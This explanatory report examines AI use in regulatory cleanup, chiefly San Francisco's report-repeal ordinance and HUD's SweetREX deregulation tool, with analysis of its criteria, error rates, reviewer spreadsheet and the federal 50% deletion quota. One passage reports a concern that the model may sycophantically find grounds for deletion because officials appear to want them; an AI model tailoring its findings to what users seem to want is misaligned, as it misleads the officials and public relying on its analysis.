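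A report that nobody produces may still be worth having. Surani and colleagues identified 1,119 federal reports that the law required agencies to make public, and found only 42 of them on the official website. Agencies might have neglected the others because nobody wanted them or because the agencies lacked the staff to write them. Agencies may also keep producing reports that are no longer useful. For example, the Federal Reserve still files an annual report on promoting $1 coins, although the government stopped producing them for circulation in 2012 and the Fed has repeatedly recommended ending the requirement.

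Departments could readily say how much work a report took and whether they still produced it, but they were less impartial about its value because some reports let outsiders check on the departments. Supervisor Shamann Walton complained that "everyone but the public" had been able to weigh in on the bill, according to the San Francisco Public Press, a local news outlet.

### What the board enacted

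The bill reached the full board on 30 June 2026, a year after its introduction. By then it was 362 pages long. The board's clerk, Angela Calvillo, had warned that the bill's official summary left out some of the changes. Mission Local reported that she and a member of her staff had struggled to work out what certain passages did. Supervisor Myrna Melgar said she had run the bill through Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to understand it. Mandelman postponed the vote for two weeks.

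The delay led to substantial changes. Supervisors restored reports on sexual harassment complaints and on small businesses that the city had helped, along with a duty to share domestic violence data with the Department on the Status of Women, Mission Local reported (2026). All 11 supervisors supported the amendments, but the amended bill passed only 7 to 4. Melgar agreed with its substance but voted against it because she thought the board had combined too many policy decisions in one bill.

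The bill received final approval on 21 July. The San Francisco Public Press reported that the bill would eliminate about 140 reports. The City Attorney had proposed eliminating the same number a year earlier, so the figure may still include the reports that supervisors restored.

Melgar was concerned, among other things, about whether the city would still track equal pay for women. The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Meeting Minutes* (2026) show that the board took the equal pay section out of the bill. An earlier ordinance had already abolished the equal pay report, so the bill had nothing left to repeal, and removing the section did not save the report. The list had gone out of date during the year between the bill's introduction and the vote. A city that takes this long to act on a search needs to check the current text again before voting.

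The sharpest disagreement was over how often the City Controller must audit departments' use of surveillance technology. The bill changed the requirement from every year to at least once every five years. Lee Hepner, who helped write the city's surveillance law, told the San Francisco Public Press that five years was too long to wait for an objective review of such fast-changing technology.

An audit of the surveillance law by the San Francisco Controller's Office (2025) found that the city might be wasting resources by closely monitoring low-risk uses, because the law did not let it match oversight to risk. But the longer interval applies to high-risk uses too. The bill still requires the Controller to check whether departments have completed their annual surveillance reports, but that check can now come up to five years later.

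### Finding a provision and judging it

STARA's accuracy figures cover only the first part of this process. Whether a provision requires a report is mostly a factual question, and a lawyer can usually check the model's answer by reading the text. But reading the text can't settle whether the city should audit surveillance every year or every five years, which depends on how much the audits cost, what they uncover and how much risk the city will accept.

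San Francisco also had advantages that a federal agency reviewing its regulations would lack. Most of the reporting duties fell on the city's own departments, so the City Attorney's Office could consult the people who wrote the reports. As the city's legislature, the board could repeal its own ordinances and drop a report simply because a majority no longer wanted it, while a federal agency needs a better reason to repeal a regulation.

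The RegLab brief also proposes using STARA to find outdated or illegal provisions. One example is a San Francisco requirement that workers on public works contracts be citizens. A reviewer has to compare this requirement with federal law, and the two probably conflict. Another example is a rule that people under 21 need a parent's written consent to get a library card, which raises a policy question about how much independence to give young adults. The published tests do not measure how accurately STARA finds outdated or illegal provisions, and separate experiments are needed to test how models handle contested legal wording.

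Stanford RegLab now offers STARA to selected policymakers and researchers, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. The system covers the statutes of all 50 states and the Code of Federal Regulations, so a federal agency could use it to list, for example, every rule that requires a company to file a form. The agency would still have to find out who reads each form and what would happen if companies stopped filing it.

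## The SweetREX tool at the US housing department

In 2025 the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) tried SweetREX, an AI tool that proposed which sections of the department's regulations to delete, whereas in San Francisco software found the required reports and people proposed which ones to cut. HUD staff had to explain in writing why any section the tool marked should stay. HUD's rules cover subjects including sex discrimination in mortgage assistance and legal aid for people facing foreclosure, according to FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD*.

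The tool came from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team that Elon Musk ran in the first months of President Trump's second term. It is named after Christopher Sweet, who was an economics and data science student on leave from the University of Chicago and had no experience in government. Scott Langmack, a DOGE staffer and senior adviser at HUD, introduced him to the department by email as a special assistant, according to The Independent's *A DOGE staffer who hasn’t even graduated college yet is using AI*.

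Sweet started with the Office of Public and Indian Housing, whose programmes serve 3.5 million households. He produced a spreadsheet of about a thousand rows listing where the tool found that HUD might have "overreached", with suggested replacement wording. The office's staff were to review the rows and send their recommendations to HUD's general counsel for approval, according to a Wired report excerpted in beSpacific's *DOGE Put a College Student in Charge of Using AI*.

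By early June the review covered the whole department. In *HUD Dereg Spreadsheets*, Langmack (2025) forwarded eleven spreadsheets to a colleague. One was a master file, and most of the others each covered a single office. One spreadsheet covered the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight, a regulator that Congress had voted to replace in 2008. Rules still listed under a defunct office are a sensible place to look for obsolete text, although the office's successor may still rely on some of them.

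Most of what is known about the tool's design comes from emails, instructions and slides that Democracy Forward, a legal group opposed to much of the administration's programme, obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. The instructions attached to Langmack's emails mention only "the system", and Democracy Forward's *Using AI for Governance and Personnel Decisions* acknowledges that the group inferred the use of AI. The inference looks sound because the same instructions and criteria appear, with small changes, in the HUD records titled *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool*, which include the tool's reviewer guide.

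### What the model received

For each section of the regulations, the program attached the statutes cited as authority for that section or for the whole part containing it. It took the citations from the online edition of the Code of Federal Regulations and fetched the statutes from the website of the US Code, the official collection of federal laws. This was a reasonable start, because a model given both the rule and its statute can compare their wording, as a lawyer would, instead of relying on its memory of the law.

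The method depends on complete citations, and HHS's clean-up had shown how long errors in a code's references can last. If the list omits the law that requires a rule, the model can't find the requirement. In one sample row of the reviewer guide, the reason given for deleting a section is that the tool found no provision requiring it, even implicitly. The tool would give the same answer whether no law required the section or it had failed to find the one that did, so gaps in the citations will tend to produce wrong deletions.

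The slide listing the model's inputs does not mention preambles, legislative history or court decisions. Without the preamble, the model usually lacks the reasons for the rule. Legislative history, such as committee reports, can help settle what Congress meant by an unclear phrase. Several of the tool's criteria come from court decisions. A Yale Journal on Regulation article that supports AI review recommended giving such a tool existing case law and having it adopt the perspective of a regulatory lawyer or judge.

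The model may have learned some of this material from its training, which teaches LLMs a good deal of law, or from SweetREX's prompts. HUD withheld the prompts, which ran to more than 8,000 words, and DOGE could have summarised the leading cases in them. But a summary of doctrine would not give the model the history of a particular rule.

### An ethics rule with general authority

The slides use one of HUD's rules, 5 CFR part 7501, to show where the citations come from. It bars most HUD employees and their spouses and minor children from holding certain investments connected with the department's work. They may not own debentures of the Federal Housing Administration, the part of HUD that insures mortgages, or a financial interest in a project that HUD subsidises. One exception lets an employee who inherits a house keep it even if the tenant already living there receives a HUD rent subsidy.

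The rule is clearly meant to stop people who administer housing subsidies from collecting them, but the laws behind it are general. The authority line in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Supplemental Standards of Ethical Conduct for Employees* cites a law that lets department heads regulate their staff's conduct, another that lets the President do so for the whole executive branch, two laws on gifts, and the Ethics in Government Act. None of them requires HUD to ban its employees from owning subsidised housing, so the right answer to the question "Is this section statutorily required?" is probably no.

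The same line cites five provisions of the government-wide ethics regulations. One of them, 5 CFR 2635.403(a), is the most specific authority for HUD's ban. It lets an agency ban its employees from holding particular investments if these would make a reasonable person doubt that the agency runs its programmes impartially. But it is a regulation, and the program fetched its legal texts from a website of statutes. Unless DOGE supplied this provision separately, the model would have received the general laws without it.

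HUD also explained the rule when it proposed changes in 2012, writing that it wanted to address "ethical issues unique to HUD", according to the Office of Government Ethics' *Supplemental Standards of Ethical Conduct for Employees* (2012). That explanation helps show why the government-wide rules were not enough, but a model given only the section and the general statutes would have to infer the reason.

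The released records do not include the tool's recommendation for this rule, and all six of its sections were still in the code in August 2026. The tool may have recommended keeping them, staff may have rejected a recommendation to remove them, or HUD may not have acted.

### Nine criteria

DOGE derived the tool's nine criteria from *Loper Bright* and from Executive Order 14219, in which President Trump told agencies in February 2025 to identify rules for repeal. The first seven criteria follow the order's categories, and DOGE added the other two, on redundancy and race.

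Five of the nine are mainly legal tests. They pick out a rule that:

- lacks a clear basis in the best reading of its statute (criterion 1)
- raises serious constitutional concerns or may exceed federal power (2)
- rests on an unlawful transfer of lawmaking power from Congress to the agency (3)
- addresses a major social, political or economic issue without clear authority from Congress (4)
- classifies people by race or treats them differently because of it, whatever the intent (9)

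Three are policy judgements, and pick out a rule that:

- imposes significant private costs that appear to outweigh its public benefits (5)
- harms national interests by unjustifiably impeding, for example, innovation or economic development (6)
- places undue burdens on small businesses or private enterprise (7)

Criterion 8, redundancy, covers a rule that repeats its statute without clarifying it or adding detail about how to carry it out.

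To apply the legal tests properly, a model needs to know court decisions as well as the statutory text. For example, the guide says a rule breaches the ban on transferring lawmaking power if it lacks a "clear statutory guiding principle". A model could easily conclude that the invented heater statute, under which an agency "may set safety standards", fails that test. But courts have accepted much vaguer instructions, such as an order to regulate in the public interest, and the Supreme Court has almost never struck down a statute on this ground. The race criterion also depends on case law. HUD runs housing programmes for Native American tribes, and since 1974 the Supreme Court has treated some preferences for tribal members as political rather than racial.

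Applying the policy criteria would require evidence that the inputs slide doesn't mention. For example, the heater rule's value depended on how many fires it prevented, which neither its text nor its statute would show. The guide describes each of the three criteria as a "high-level" consideration or judgement, which may be a fair description of what a model can offer without figures. An official could use such an answer to justify looking more closely at a rule, but it would be weak grounds for repeal.

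The guide also presents all nine as criteria for "determining compliance", but a costly rule can comply fully with the law, and *Loper Bright* does not make small-business costs a test of whether an agency has authority. Jacobin's *Trump Officials Built an AI Tool to Turbocharge Deregulation* overstates the cost test when it describes SweetREX as programmed to eliminate rules that imposed costs on private enterprises. The written test required the costs to be significant and to appear to outweigh the public benefits, so an expensive rule that saves more than it costs should pass.

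None of the nine criteria covers whether a rule is obsolete or whether its purpose still holds. Redundancy comes closest, but a section about a programme that closed in 1995 may not repeat anything in the statute. In the guide, DOGE asks staff to manually add rules tied to defunct programmes and outdated requirements. HHS and Ohio had started with such text, while HUD's tool focused on the harder legal and economic questions.

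### Caught between two criteria

Two of the criteria cover opposite problems, rules that repeat the statute and rules that go beyond it. Suppose Congress had written that every portable heater must switch off when it tips over. A regulation that repeats the sentence is redundant. A regulation that requires the heater to switch off within five seconds adds something useful, but a model looking for overreach may flag it because Congress never mentioned five seconds.

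A regulation can meet both criteria if the model applies them carefully. The redundancy criterion exempts text that clarifies a statute or adds detail, and the best reading of a statute often leaves such detail to the agency. But the guide's opening makes careful application less likely, because it describes the goal as removing anything that "may represent potential overreach" or that imposes unnecessary burdens beyond what Congress has legislated. The words "may" and "potential" set a low bar for removal, and most useful regulations add something to their statutes.

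A sample in the reviewer guide shows both kinds of text marked for deletion. It comes from an Agriculture Department rule on sugar, with brackets around the first two paragraphs, which the tool proposed to cut. The first penalises a processor that knowingly sells more sugar than its allocation. *Penalties and assessments* (2014), in the Code of Federal Regulations, sets the penalty at three times the sugar's market value. The U.S. Code imposes the same penalty in nearly the same words, so deleting the paragraph would leave the processor's liability unchanged. The rule would be a few lines shorter, but readers would have to look up the penalty in the statute instead of finding it beside the other sugar rules.

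The second paragraph adds a provision that lets the Commodity Credit Corporation, which runs the sugar programme, collect damages set out in an agreement if a processor ends the year with surplus allocation because it supplied incomplete or wrong information. A later paragraph in the same section requires any penalty under that provision to be shared among the growers who supplied the excess. If the agency deletes the provision but keeps the later paragraph, that paragraph will refer to a provision that no longer exists, which is the kind of error HHS had used software to find. DOGE had anticipated the problem, since the guide has a column where reviewers can repair such references, but someone still has to notice them.

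The sample doesn't include the tool's reason for bracketing either paragraph. DOGE may have chosen the sample only to show staff how to fill in the columns.

### What happens with nine chances to be wrong

The guide does not state how many of the nine criteria a section must meet before the tool marks it, or how the criteria relate to the separate finding on whether a statute requires the section. The number required greatly affects how often the tool marks sound sections by mistake. Suppose each criterion wrongly catches a sound section 5% of the time, and the errors are independent. The chance that none of the nine catches it is 0.95⁹, or about 63%. If meeting one criterion is enough, the tool would wrongly mark about 37% of sound sections.

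In practice, the errors would not be independent. A model that overestimates a rule's cost to small firms will probably also overestimate its cost to private parties generally, so the errors would overlap and the total would be lower. If the errors on all nine criteria always occurred on the same rules, the total would be 5%.

Requiring a section to fail two criteria would cut the illustrative figure from 37% to about 7%, but it would also spare some bad rules. An unconstitutional rule should be repealed even if it is cheap, clearly written and popular with small businesses. The best argument for letting a single criterion mark a section is that the first pass then catches more of the rules that should go, and staff can unmark those that should stay. Whether marking too many sections does any harm depends on how easily staff can unmark them.

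### The reviewer's spreadsheet

Each row of the spreadsheet covers one section of the regulations. The tool gives a yes or no answer on whether a statute requires that section, with an explanation, and staff of the relevant programme choose "agree" or "disagree". The instructions set out four possible outcomes.

| Tool's finding | Staff response | Outcome for the section | Explanation requested | What staff do next |
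|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not required | Agree | Delete | None | Stop reviewing the text |
| Not required | Disagree | Keep | Three to four sentences | Look for parts to cut |
| Required | Agree | Keep | None | Look for parts to cut |
| Required | Disagree | Delete | About one sentence | Stop reviewing the text |

Staff could also choose "exclude" to take a section out of the process. The guide suggests this for a section already covered by another rulemaking, or one that an agency had negotiated with the affected groups. Before any deletion, staff recommended a procedure for it, and the programme's managers and lead lawyer each had to sign off.

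According to the guide, "the proposed regulatory eliminations are the default case", so a marked section is deleted unless someone argues for keeping it. This default is safer than the automatic expiry that HHS had proposed, because someone at HUD had to approve each deletion. But objecting took more work than approving, since it required a paragraph rather than a single selection.

For example, an employee who thinks 40 of 100 sections marked as not required should stay would have to write 120 to 160 sentences and then go through each section again for smaller cuts, while one who agrees with all 100 recommendations would write nothing. In the guide, DOGE also promises to go over staff's suggested changes with them, sometimes with a lawyer present, but mentions no such meeting for staff who accept the recommendations.

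The riskiest choice calls for the least explanation. If the tool finds that a statute requires a section and staff want to delete it anyway, the guide calls for about one sentence. Yet if the tool is right, the agency has no power to drop the requirement. Lawyers might catch the mistake later, and one sentence is sometimes enough, for example if Congress repealed the statute last year. But according to the guide, these explanations will feed into the draft repeal. A reviewer who writes three sentences to justify keeping a rule and one to justify deleting it has given less support to the decision that needs more.

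The guide also treats a section that no statute requires as if it had no basis in statute. One step is to determine whether a section is statutorily required, but the next describes a section that the tool would delete as one that "lacks a statutory basis". The heater rule has a statutory basis although no statute requires it. Staff could keep such a rule as "necessary for another reason", but they would have to recognise that a correct legal finding had led to a bad recommendation, and then write the required paragraph.

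SweetREX may also have made the opposite mistake, treating a law that permits a rule as one that requires it. In one sample, the tool had evidently found a section to be required, since disagreeing would delete it, but the explanation cites a law "authorizing" something. Such mistakes would have protected some rules that the agency was free to repeal. A single sample can't show how often this happened, but it is a reason not to assume that every error favored deletion.

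Software that judges one section at a time can miss how that section affects others, as another sample row shows. The tool reviewed a one-sentence rule that forbids prune handlers to handle prunes "except in accordance with the provisions of this part". It described the rule as a "general compliance statement" and found no law requiring it. But the rule requires handlers to follow the other sections, so deleting it in an active programme could weaken all of them.

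A much better reason to repeal the prune sentence was that the Agriculture Department had suspended it indefinitely in 2005, according to a note in the Code of Federal Regulations. A search for suspended rules would have found the sentence without any analysis of the statute.

Under the guide, staff who want to improve a rule can mark a section as needing substantive revision only "as a last resort", when neither full nor partial deletion is feasible. A reviewer following the spreadsheet would therefore consider a change such as allowing a cheaper heater switch only after ruling out deletion.

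### Arguments for the deletion default

There is a reasonable case for making staff defend old rules. The people who know the rules best often wrote them or have jobs that depend on them, and staff at HHS had kept postponing their reviews. If employees can keep a rule by leaving a cell blank, many will. If a department can't write four sentences in favour of a requirement, it should probably ask why it imposes that requirement.

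Unlike a percentage target, SweetREX also gave HUD's reviewers a reason for each recommendation and showed how a section would read after the cuts. Reviewers could in principle reject every recommendation, whereas Ohio's agencies had to cut 30% of their restrictions whatever they found. The completed spreadsheets would record each disagreement, so HUD could work out how often its staff rejected the tool's advice.

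DOGE's slides were less neutral. They promoted the tool as a way for agencies to meet their deregulation targets, and DOGE's wider plan was to delete half of all federal regulations. Anyone defending a rule that the tool had recommended deleting was therefore opposing a result that management wanted. One person familiar with the released records told FedScoop that this worried them because AI models tend to be sycophantic, giving the answer that the user seems to want. If the prompt suggests that officials want deletions, the model may find grounds for them. This is plausible, but it can't be confirmed from the guide alone, since DOGE wrote the guide for staff and the withheld prompt may be more balanced.

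Some supporters of AI review also want more neutral instructions. RealClearPolicy's *AI Tools for an Overburdened Regulatory System* (2026) argues that AI can compare an agency's rule with its statute and assess whether the law permits it, but that officials need to check that the prompts do not steer the AI towards a particular outcome. A neutral version of HUD's spreadsheet would not be hard to design. It could require staff to justify deleting a rule at the same length as keeping it, and put "required" and "authorised" in separate columns.

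### Staff control and reported errors

In a presentation dated 1 July 2025, DOGE reported that the tool had completed "decisions on 1,083 regulatory sections" at HUD in under two weeks. The Washington Post obtained the presentation, and beSpacific's *DOGE builds AI tool to cut 50 percent of federal regulations* excerpts the Post's report. Three HUD employees confirmed to the Post that an AI tool had recently reviewed hundreds, perhaps more than a thousand, lines of regulations.

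These were reviews of regulations, and the presentation's wording doesn't support the claim in The Daily Beast's *DOGE Goons Use AI to Delete Hundreds of Federal Regulations* that the tool had already removed 1,083 of them. A HUD spokesperson said at the time that the department had completed no decisions on using AI to cut regulations and that "the process is far from final", according to The Lowdown Blog (2025). The presentation and HUD's statement may be compatible if DOGE counted an answer in the spreadsheet as a decision and HUD counted only a final choice to repeal.

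The speed is hard to interpret. Ten working days for 1,083 sections means about 108 a day, which would be impossible for one careful lawyer. Split among ten offices, that is about eleven a day each, which a small team could manage if the sections were short and simple. It is also unclear from the presentation whether the two weeks included the staff's work or only the software's.

The only public account of the tool's errors comes from one unnamed HUD employee who spoke to the Post. The employee said the AI "read the language wrong" in "a couple places", marking a rule's language as going beyond the statute when the rule was correct. Thubron, in *DOGE's AI tool misreads law*, describes the same account, writing that the tool's output said the people who drafted the regulations had misunderstood the law, when the tool had misread it.

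Errors of this kind can lead directly to a wrong deletion, because under the best-reading criterion a misread statute can result in a finding that the agency lacked authority. The employee did not say how many errors there were, and the published accounts do not identify the sections. Without an error rate, the reported mistakes are not enough to judge the tool's accuracy. Staff caught these mistakes, which is some evidence that the review worked, but they may have missed others.

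DOGE's slides don't include an error rate either. They include a table comparing "DOGE ai" with "Other ai" on thirteen features, such as taking data from several sources and measuring deletions by word count. Every row has "Yes" for DOGE's tool and "No" for its unnamed rivals. A more useful test would have compared SweetREX's findings on a random sample of sections with those of experienced housing lawyers who hadn't seen the tool's answers.

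A former Labor Department employee made a broader criticism to FedScoop, arguing that *Loper Bright* describes only vaguely how Congress can leave choices to an agency, and that it is "infeasible" for an LLM to make reasoned judgements about them. That seems too strong. The decision gives examples of such wording, and a capable model given the opinion and the right statute could produce an analysis worth a lawyer's time. The more serious doubt is whether SweetREX had those materials and whether its users were open to any answer.

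DOGE responded to concerns about errors by saying that people made the choices. It promised on one slide that "Agency Policy and Legal Teams Make All The Decisions", and on another it assured staff that they were in full control of which regulations stay or go. HUD's spokesperson likewise said that the tool was meant to add to the judgement and expertise of staff, not replace them. One HUD employee, quoted by Wired, thought it sounded "crazy" to have AI recommend changes to regulations but appreciated how much the project relied on "real people to confirm and make changes".

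The reply has some merit. A programme officer could overrule the tool, a lawyer could overrule the programme officer, and reviewers who disagreed could flag the conflict for someone to resolve. But the power to overrule the tool doesn't guarantee that staff will check its work closely. According to the slides for staff, the research on statutory requirements was already complete and "all you do" is review the spreadsheet. Such assurances encourage automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough. An employee who trusts DOGE's assurances has little reason to look up a statute missing from the tool's list, and the employee who found the misreadings had to ignore the implied advice that further checking was unnecessary.

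DOGE also told agencies that the tool's "evidence-backed flags" would protect them in court. Flags based on a misread statute will instead weaken an agency's defense. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Trump Administration Using AI to Speed Up Deregulatory Effort After Loper Bright* describes "enormous potential" in using AI to search the federal code for duplication and departures from statute. It also warns that an agency usually can't change the reasons it publishes with a final rule, and that a court could reject an error-laden rule even if the mistake is small and easy to correct. Officials who want their repeals to survive in court have as much reason to check the tool as people who want to keep the rules.

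### Whether any repeal came from the tool

No published account has traced a completed repeal at HUD to SweetREX. One of FedScoop's sources said that the released records do not show whether HUD wrote or rescinded any rule on the tool's recommendation, and that searching the Federal Register would not settle the question. The reasons given in a repeal notice could have come from software, a lawyer or both.

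HUD's public inventory of its AI uses does not list SweetREX, and the department's press office did not answer FedScoop's questions about whether HUD had deployed it. The omission could mean that HUD dropped the tool after the trial or did not count it as a reportable use.

Matching each recommendation in the completed spreadsheets to the staff's response and any later repeal would show much more clearly which deletions began with the tool, which ones staff added, and how often staff kept a section the tool had marked. If HUD used the tool's explanation in a repeal notice, the wording might match too.

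## The federal target of deleting half of all regulations

HUD's review was an early trial of a much larger plan. In the July 2025 presentation that reported HUD's results, DOGE proposed running its tool on the whole federal code and deleting half of all regulations by 20 January 2026, the first anniversary of President Trump's second inauguration. The plan grew out of two executive orders, but neither contains that target.

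### Ten for one, and seven kinds of bad rule

Trump signed Executive Order 14192, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (Federal Register, 2025), on 31 January 2025. It requires an agency that proposes or issues a new regulation to identify at least ten existing ones to repeal, unless the law prohibits this. Savings from the repeals must offset the new rule's cost. The order also required the total cost of the rules finalised in fiscal year 2025, which ended that September, to be "significantly less than zero". It counts guidance documents, memoranda and policy statements as regulations, but exempts military, national security and immigration rules, among others.

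Under the ten-for-one requirement, the number of repeals depends on how many new rules agencies issue. An agency that issues none doesn't have to repeal anything, and agencies would have to issue 10,000 new rules to be required to repeal 100,000.

Executive Order 14219, signed on 19 February, has no numerical target. It gave agency heads 60 days to review all their regulations with their DOGE team leads and send OIRA a list of those that fell into any of seven classes (Federal Register, *Ensuring Lawful Governance*, 2025). DOGE turned these legal and economic classes into the first seven SweetREX criteria. OIRA and the agencies would then plan to "rescind or modify" the listed rules "as appropriate". A rule does not belong on the list merely because no statute requires it.

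The second order could also weaken a rule before it was repealed. It told agencies, where their legal duties and public safety allowed, to give low priority to enforcing rules that depart from the best reading of their statutes. An agency that misread a statute might stop enforcing a sound rule without the public notice that a repeal normally involves.

### The July 2025 presentation

DOGE expected its tool to analyse about 200,000 regulations and find about 100,000 worth cutting, mostly automatically but with some staff feedback, according to a Washington Post report excerpted by beSpacific. The main test was whether the law still required a rule. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes a second test, which was whether the department needed the rule to operate effectively. That test would protect some rules that no statute requires. It might not protect the invented heater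 rule, because a product safety agency could operate effectively without it, even though people with heaters in their homes need it.

According to Engadget's *DOGE is reportedly pushing an AI tool*, agencies had until 1 September to complete their lists, which DOGE thought would take less than four weeks. DOGE would then combine them into a "delete list" of half of all federal regulations. That left 20 weeks for the repeals. For a significant rule, a full White House review of the proposal and a 30-day comment period could take 17 of those, before the agency had answered any comments. The schedule was realistic only if agencies skipped public comment for most repeals, as a presidential memorandum in April 2025 had urged for certain rules.

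The best argument for using software was the amount of labour involved. The Committee to Unleash Prosperity's *AI Tool Will Help DOGE Eat Federal Regulations* estimates that reviewing 100,000 regulations without AI would take 3.6 million hours, or 450 full-time staff working for a whole presidential term. It estimates that AI would save 93% of those hours. The remaining 7% comes to about two and a half hours per regulation, enough for a specialist to check a short section against its statute. But finishing those checks in four weeks would take nearly 1,600 people working full time.

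DOGE put the cost of complying with federal rules at $3.1 trillion a year and expected to save $1.5 trillion of that by cutting half the rules, Thubron reports. It also projected $600 billion in investment, $1.1 trillion in extra sales and $85 billion in federal spending cuts, for a total of about $3.3 trillion a year. The Cato Institute says this total appears to be based on flawed logic.

Halving the number of rules would halve the cost only if the deleted rules cost as much on average as the others, but obsolete rules cost very little. The breakdown also counts sales revenue as a net gain, even though companies have to spend money to produce what they sell. It doesn't subtract the benefits that would be lost, such as the fire protection that the heater rule provides.

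White House spokesman Harrison Fields responded that officials were exploring all options, had not approved any single plan and were still at an early stage, according to Fox Business' *DOGE develops innovative AI tool to eliminate unnecessary federal regulations*. The 50% cut was therefore DOGE's goal, which the White House had not publicly adopted.

### The claim about the consumer finance regulator

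DOGE reported in the same presentation that its tool had written "100% of deregulations" at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which regulates mortgages, credit cards and other consumer finance. Writing repeals would be a larger role than the tool had at HUD, where it recommended deletions for staff to consider. But the percentage means little without the number of repeals.

OIRA's *Regulatory Reform under Executive Order 14192* lists the CFPB among the agencies that issued no regulatory or deregulatory actions under the order in fiscal year 2025, which ended in September. OIRA counted only final actions, so the tool may have drafted proposals that the bureau had not yet finalised. DOGE's claim is at most evidence of drafting, not of completed repeals.

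### What a quota does to an imperfect tool

The 50% figure was in practice a quota, because DOGE fixed the size of the final list before the agencies' lists were due. DOGE could reply that it was a finding, since one slide read "50% of all federal regulations can be eliminated" (Bravender, 2025, *Trump team eyes deep reg cuts with help from AI*). If the tool had correctly found that no statute requires half of the rules, the figure would be a useful estimate of how much choice agencies have.

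Nobody has measured what share of the 200,000 rules deserves removal. If it were 10%, there would be 20,000 rules to remove and 180,000 to keep. A tool that classified 90% of each group correctly would flag 18,000 rules for removal correctly and another 18,000 by mistake.

That makes 36,000 flagged rules, so to reach 100,000, officials would have to delete another 64,000 that the tool hadn't flagged. Nearly all of those would deserve to stay. Even with a perfect tool, if only 20,000 rules deserve removal, any list of 100,000 must include at least 80,000 that deserve to stay.

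The result depends heavily on the assumed share. The last column of the table applies if officials delete everything the tool flags and choose any further deletions at random.

| Rules that deserve removal | Rightly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Further deletions needed | Fewest sound rules deleted, with a perfect tool | Sound rules deleted, with this tool |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 18,000 | 18,000 | 64,000 | 80,000 | about 81,200 |
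| 30% | 54,000 | 14,000 | 32,000 | 40,000 | about 44,500 |
| 50% | 90,000 | 10,000 | 0 | 0 | 10,000 |

If 50% of the rules should be deleted, the tool causes all 10,000 wrong deletions and the quota adds none. If only 10% should be, the quota causes most of the damage, and a better tool would barely help. Officials would probably not choose at random, though, and might meet the quota by deleting the least important of the sound rules, which would do less harm.

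A quota also makes it harder for staff to correct mistakes. Without one, an employee who takes a sound rule off the deletion list just makes the list shorter, but with a quota someone has to find another rule to delete in its place. In the 10% case, staff who caught all 18,000 wrong flags would be left with 18,000 correct deletions, 82,000 short of the target.

Targets can still be useful, because agencies tend to put off reviewing old rules, as HHS found. A target for the number of rules reviewed by a certain date would push them to do the reviews without setting in advance how many rules to repeal.

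### What agencies had repealed by the deadline

In December 2025, the White House (2025) announced that agencies had completed 646 deregulatory actions and five regulatory ones in fiscal year 2025, a ratio of 129 to 1. The ten-for-one order required only 50 repeals for five new rules. But OIRA used different criteria for the two counts in the ratio, including deregulatory actions of any size but only new rules that were both significant and costly.

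Only 218 of the 646 actions changed the Code of Federal Regulations. The other 428 concerned guidance documents, policy letters and internal agency materials, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Behind the $211.8 Billion* (2026). New administrations routinely withdraw such documents issued by their predecessors.

These totals can't be compared directly with DOGE's 100,000. DOGE had counted sections at HUD and may have done the same for the whole government. OIRA counts actions, and one action can remove many sections. OIRA's accounting also stops nearly four months before the January deadline and does not include the number of sections removed.

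The cut fell far short of the target. Agencies issued 2,441 regulations of all kinds in 2025, according to Dobkin and colleagues. Many were not repeals, and even if all had been, they would have had to remove an average of 41 rules each to reach DOGE's target of 100,000.

The GW Regulatory Studies Center found that most of the 218 changes to the code removed text that no longer had any effect. For example, the Agriculture Department deleted rules for tobacco programmes that Congress had ended more than 20 years earlier. These deletions are worthwhile but save very little money, since nobody was still complying with the rules.

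The official savings of $211.8 billion are hard to accept at face value. The Treasury accounts for 61% of them, although none of its 118 actions was a rulemaking. Many were notices declaring old tax rulings obsolete, including guidance on a provision that Congress had repealed in 2013. The Department of Homeland Security counted the removal of chemical security standards whose legal authority had lapsed in 2023. Another $25.4 billion came from letting airline passengers keep their shoes on at security, according to the American Action Forum's *Week in Regulation*, which found no documentation explaining the figure. The forum, a centre-right think tank, estimated net savings of $129.7 billion for the calendar year in its annual review, *2025* (2026), with most of that coming from two actions.

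The $211.8 billion is also a present value, which is the total value today of savings that continue indefinitely. OIRA explains that multiplying it by 0.07 gives the yearly amount, about $14.8 billion. That is roughly 1% of the $1.5 trillion a year that DOGE expected to save in compliance costs.

Agencies did issue fewer new rules. The number of economically significant final rules fell from 129 in 2024 to 43 in 2025, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center. Part of the drop is normal, because agencies rush to finish rules in a president's last year, and Trump's first administration issued only 23 such rules in its first year.

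### The 2026 plan

On 3 July 2026, OIRA published a regulatory plan covering 702 deregulatory actions, up from 482 in the 2025 plan, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin maps out sweeping rollback of regulations*. Agencies may change or abandon these planned actions. The American Action Forum's *The 2026 Unified Agenda* (2026) counts more in the broader agenda published with the plan, with 1,074 entries marked as deregulatory from the ten most active agencies alone.

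The 50% goal does not appear in OIRA's *Introduction to the 2026 Regulatory Plan* (2026). Even the ten-for-one campaign has become less prominent, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Regulatory Plan needs a regulatory plan*. The institute supports deregulation but complains that the public has to search the underlying data to find out which rules the administration is cutting.

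The American Action Forum found that from October 2025 to 2 July 2026, agencies finalised 70 deregulatory and 11 regulatory rules with measurable economic effects. That ratio of about 6.4 to one is short of the ten-to-one goal, though the forum leaves out the less formal actions that OIRA counts.

OIRA projects savings of $1.5 trillion for fiscal year 2026. DOGE's estimate for compliance costs is also $1.5 trillion, but that is an annual figure. If OIRA is again using present values, its projection amounts to about $105 billion a year.

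Most of that would come from the Environmental Protection Agency's repeal of its 2009 endangerment finding, which the agency estimated would save $1.09 trillion. In that finding, the agency had concluded that greenhouse gases from vehicles may harm public health, which supported limits on car emissions. The agency did not need software to identify the finding as a candidate for repeal. A search for obsolete text would not settle whether the repeal was wise, because that depends on climate science, the law and the value of the lost benefits.

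### How much of this involved AI

These official totals don't separate repeals that began with an AI tool from other repeals. In August 2026, SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026) still described the government's use of AI in rulemaking as "experimentation".

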